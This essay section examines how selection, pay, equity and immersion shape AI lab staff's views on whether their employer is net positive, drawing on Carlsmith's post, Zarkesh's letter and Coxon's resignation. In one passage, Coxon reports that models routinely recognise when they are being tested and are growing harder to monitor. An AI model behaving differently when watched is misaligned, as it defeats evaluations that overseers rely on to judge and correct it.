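Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* is unusually useful because it is dated 3 November 2025, about two weeks before he started work. Besides giving his overall verdict and a double-digit probability of catastrophe, he wrote that he thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, and that he might have pushed harder for regulation. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would.

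These details make the post a better baseline than a plain yes would be, because they let readers detect changes in Carlsmith's views even if his verdict stays the same. In 2028, he might still call Anthropic net positive but have come to think that misalignment is a modest problem and that dropping out would be foolish.

He was glad to have published many of his main opinions before facing the echo chamber he worried about. He also planned to keep in touch with people with a variety of views on AI, and to manage his finances so he could afford to leave.

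The post is decent but imperfect evidence of selection. Carlsmith approved of Anthropic before it paid him, but he had already accepted the job, so recruitment could have influenced him. He also showed a draft to the communications staff at both organisations. But he didn't treat the question as decisive for taking the job, so his approval is a little more informative than that of someone who did. The post can't show how working at Anthropic affects a person's beliefs until Carlsmith answers the same questions again.

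Carlsmith's job was to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The comments under the post turned into a debate about equity in the company. One reader thought that anyone taking a job like this should first make sure they wouldn't lose a lot of money by concluding that a model was unsafe.

An Anthropic employee with equity said it hardly affects their decisions, and that they couldn't remember ever thinking about it when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. Another commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had reason to be sceptical, but considered other pressures much stronger, including their social environment and having a secure, high-status job. If that is right, immersion matters more than pay, though introspection is a poor way to compare the two.

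Another participant in the discussion granted that colleagues might distort a person's judgment more than shares do, and concluded that staff should plan for both problems. Participants also disagreed about how equity affects credibility. A warning about AI might be more believable from someone who stands to lose money by giving it, but outsiders often assume that talk of extinction is good for business, which makes a shareholder's warning sound like marketing.

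Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider later. He wanted to be able to donate some of it, but acknowledged that he also cared about his own freedom and about helping his family. He pointed out that a cash salary creates some of the same pressure, since an employee who makes trouble could lose it. He also raised a problem with asking only safety staff to give up equity. The rule might keep incentives from changing their views, but if their jobs paid much less than others at the company, fewer researchers who care about both safety and money would take them.

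According to one employee in the discussion, Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity. Suppose an early employee has $10 million in shares and pledges half. If the value of the match follows the share price, charities would receive:

$5 million + (3 × $5 million) = $20 million

Counting the $5 million the employee keeps, $25 million now depends on the share price, up from $10 million before the pledge. An employee who cares little about luxury but a lot about malaria could therefore feel more pressure to believe in the company after pledging.

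### What people say after leaving

Shaya Zarkesh has come closer than anyone else in this record to answering the net positive question both before and after working at a lab. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, partly out of a belief that the world would be better off if people who understood the risks were building advanced AI. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explains quitting about three months before the letter, partly after losing confidence "that the world was better off because Anthropic existed."

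Zarkesh's account shows both selection and belief change. Zarkesh joined Anthropic as a believer and thinks the company selects for altruistic people. Over nearly two years, Zarkesh became less confident in the company despite its pay and the approval of colleagues. Pay and approval can't easily explain a loss of confidence, so evidence or argument probably played a part.

The letter's main argument is that good intentions can become an excuse for racing. If you think your company is more likely than its rivals to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety. Zarkesh describes Anthropic moving from doubts about whether to do capabilities research at all, to staying near the frontier without accelerating it, to thinking it desirable to push ahead. Outsiders can check this history against what the company published at the time,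 but they could still disagree about what it means, because a company might also have good reasons to adjust its strategy as circumstances change.

Zarkesh's views shifted further after leaving, during hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026) reports that Zarkesh realised only then how much motivated reasoning had shaped their judgment, and found that shared biases are harder to see when everyone around you is clever and well-meaning. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) reports that Zarkesh had described the culture as a "hive mind" while still working there, but hadn't appreciated how far its distrust of other companies might be turning potential partners into enemies.

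This resembles the demoted foremen, whose attitudes changed again after they returned to their old colleagues. It suggests that some of Zarkesh's approval depended on immersion in Anthropic. But the change could equally have come from immersion in a new group, since rivals, safety campaigners and journalists are probably more critical of Anthropic than its own staff are. Resigning may also have hardened Zarkesh's opinion, and Zarkesh may remember the original faith as firmer than it was.

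Coxon's case is harder to classify because we have no record of what he thought when he joined Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) presented his resignation as a response to what he saw during three years there, but he may have had doubts from the start. He gave up his equity to leave, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). That makes his sincerity hard to doubt, though he could still be wrong.

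Coxon's statements were also milder than the headlines. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners in future, just as AI models were becoming harder to monitor. He said it was now "just a daily fact" of working with these models that they recognize when someone is testing them. Outsiders can investigate that claim, but they have little way of checking how Anthropic will behave under pressure.

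These two accounts can't show how common disillusionment is. Someone who joins with doubts, comes to approve of the company and then leaves to look after a parent has no obvious reason to publish a letter about it, and few newspapers would cover the departure.

### Whether each lab trusts only itself

Zarkesh and Coxon describe Anthropic's distrust of its rivals. Zarkesh thinks the company pushes the frontier largely because it doesn't believe anyone else could safely lead, which gives it a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. When OpenAI published data about its training, Zarkesh thought people at Anthropic would be more likely to see it as a competitive tactic than a sincere attempt to cooperate. Coxon said there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Marks wrote that fear of "less responsible" competitors is one reason companies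 keep building.

If staff at every lab argued that their employer is net positive because its competitors are less responsible, many of them would have to be wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI can't each be less responsible than the other, so staff at one or both would be relying on a false premise. That would be a good reason to discount the argument when staff make it, but it wouldn't show how they came to believe it. People who trust OpenAI most may choose to work there, or they may start to trust it after they arrive.

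The evidence for a symmetrical pattern is thin, however, because the clearest descriptions of it come from people who have worked at Anthropic. Some OpenAI staff seem to sympathise with Anthropic. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI workers' political donations sided with Anthropic. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees wanted their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

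Both examples show that working at OpenAI hasn't led everyone there to adopt its leaders' opinions. They don't show which company these employees trust more, because a person can agree with Anthropic about regulation or weapons and still think OpenAI will build safer AI. Sympathy for Anthropic within OpenAI may once have been stronger, since the engineers who most preferred Anthropic could move there, and far more engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse.

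### What outsiders don't get to hear

Contracts and communications rules affect which opinions become public. OpenAI's old exit agreements are one example, and Carlsmith's post lists secret non-disparagement agreements among the controversies about Anthropic. Such terms mostly suppress criticism, so a lack of complaints from the people they covered is very weak evidence that those people were content.

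The publishing rules for current staff can be looser than outsiders might expect. Carlsmith agreed to get Anthropic's approval for anything he published about his work there. He could write freely about other subjects, including AI, as long as he made clear he was speaking for himself, and he planned to keep the communications team informed. He called this arrangement workable but expected some informal pressure. He said he would have a strong reason to leave if it kept him from writing what he wanted.

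Even mild pressure could badly distort what outsiders hear. Suppose 800 of a company's 1,000 staff approve of it and the other 200 have doubts. Suppose also that 10% of the approvers say so in public, but only 2% of the doubters do. Another 100 people have left, half of them with doubts. In this group, 20% of the doubters speak out, but only 2% of the approvers do.

| | Approve in public | Doubt in public | Share of public statements approving |
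|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff | 80 | 4 | 95% |
| Former staff | 1 | 10 | 9% |

In the example, 80% of current staff and 50% of former staff approve, and nobody changed their mind after leaving. But a reader of the public record would see almost unanimous approval from current staff and almost unanimous doubt from former staff, and might conclude that leaving helps people recognize problems they had missed.

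Contracts aren't the only reason former staff stay quiet. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Mrinank Sharma wrote of wanting to say goodbye honestly before "entering a period of quiet", and was surprised when a resignation letter drew invitations from podcasts and news programmes. Someone who saw that happen to a former colleague might well decide to leave without writing a letter.

Staff who stay may also do most of their arguing in private. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe a dispute at OpenAI. Employees who win such a dispute have less reason to resign or go to the press, so outsiders may hear less about dissent at companies that respond well to it.
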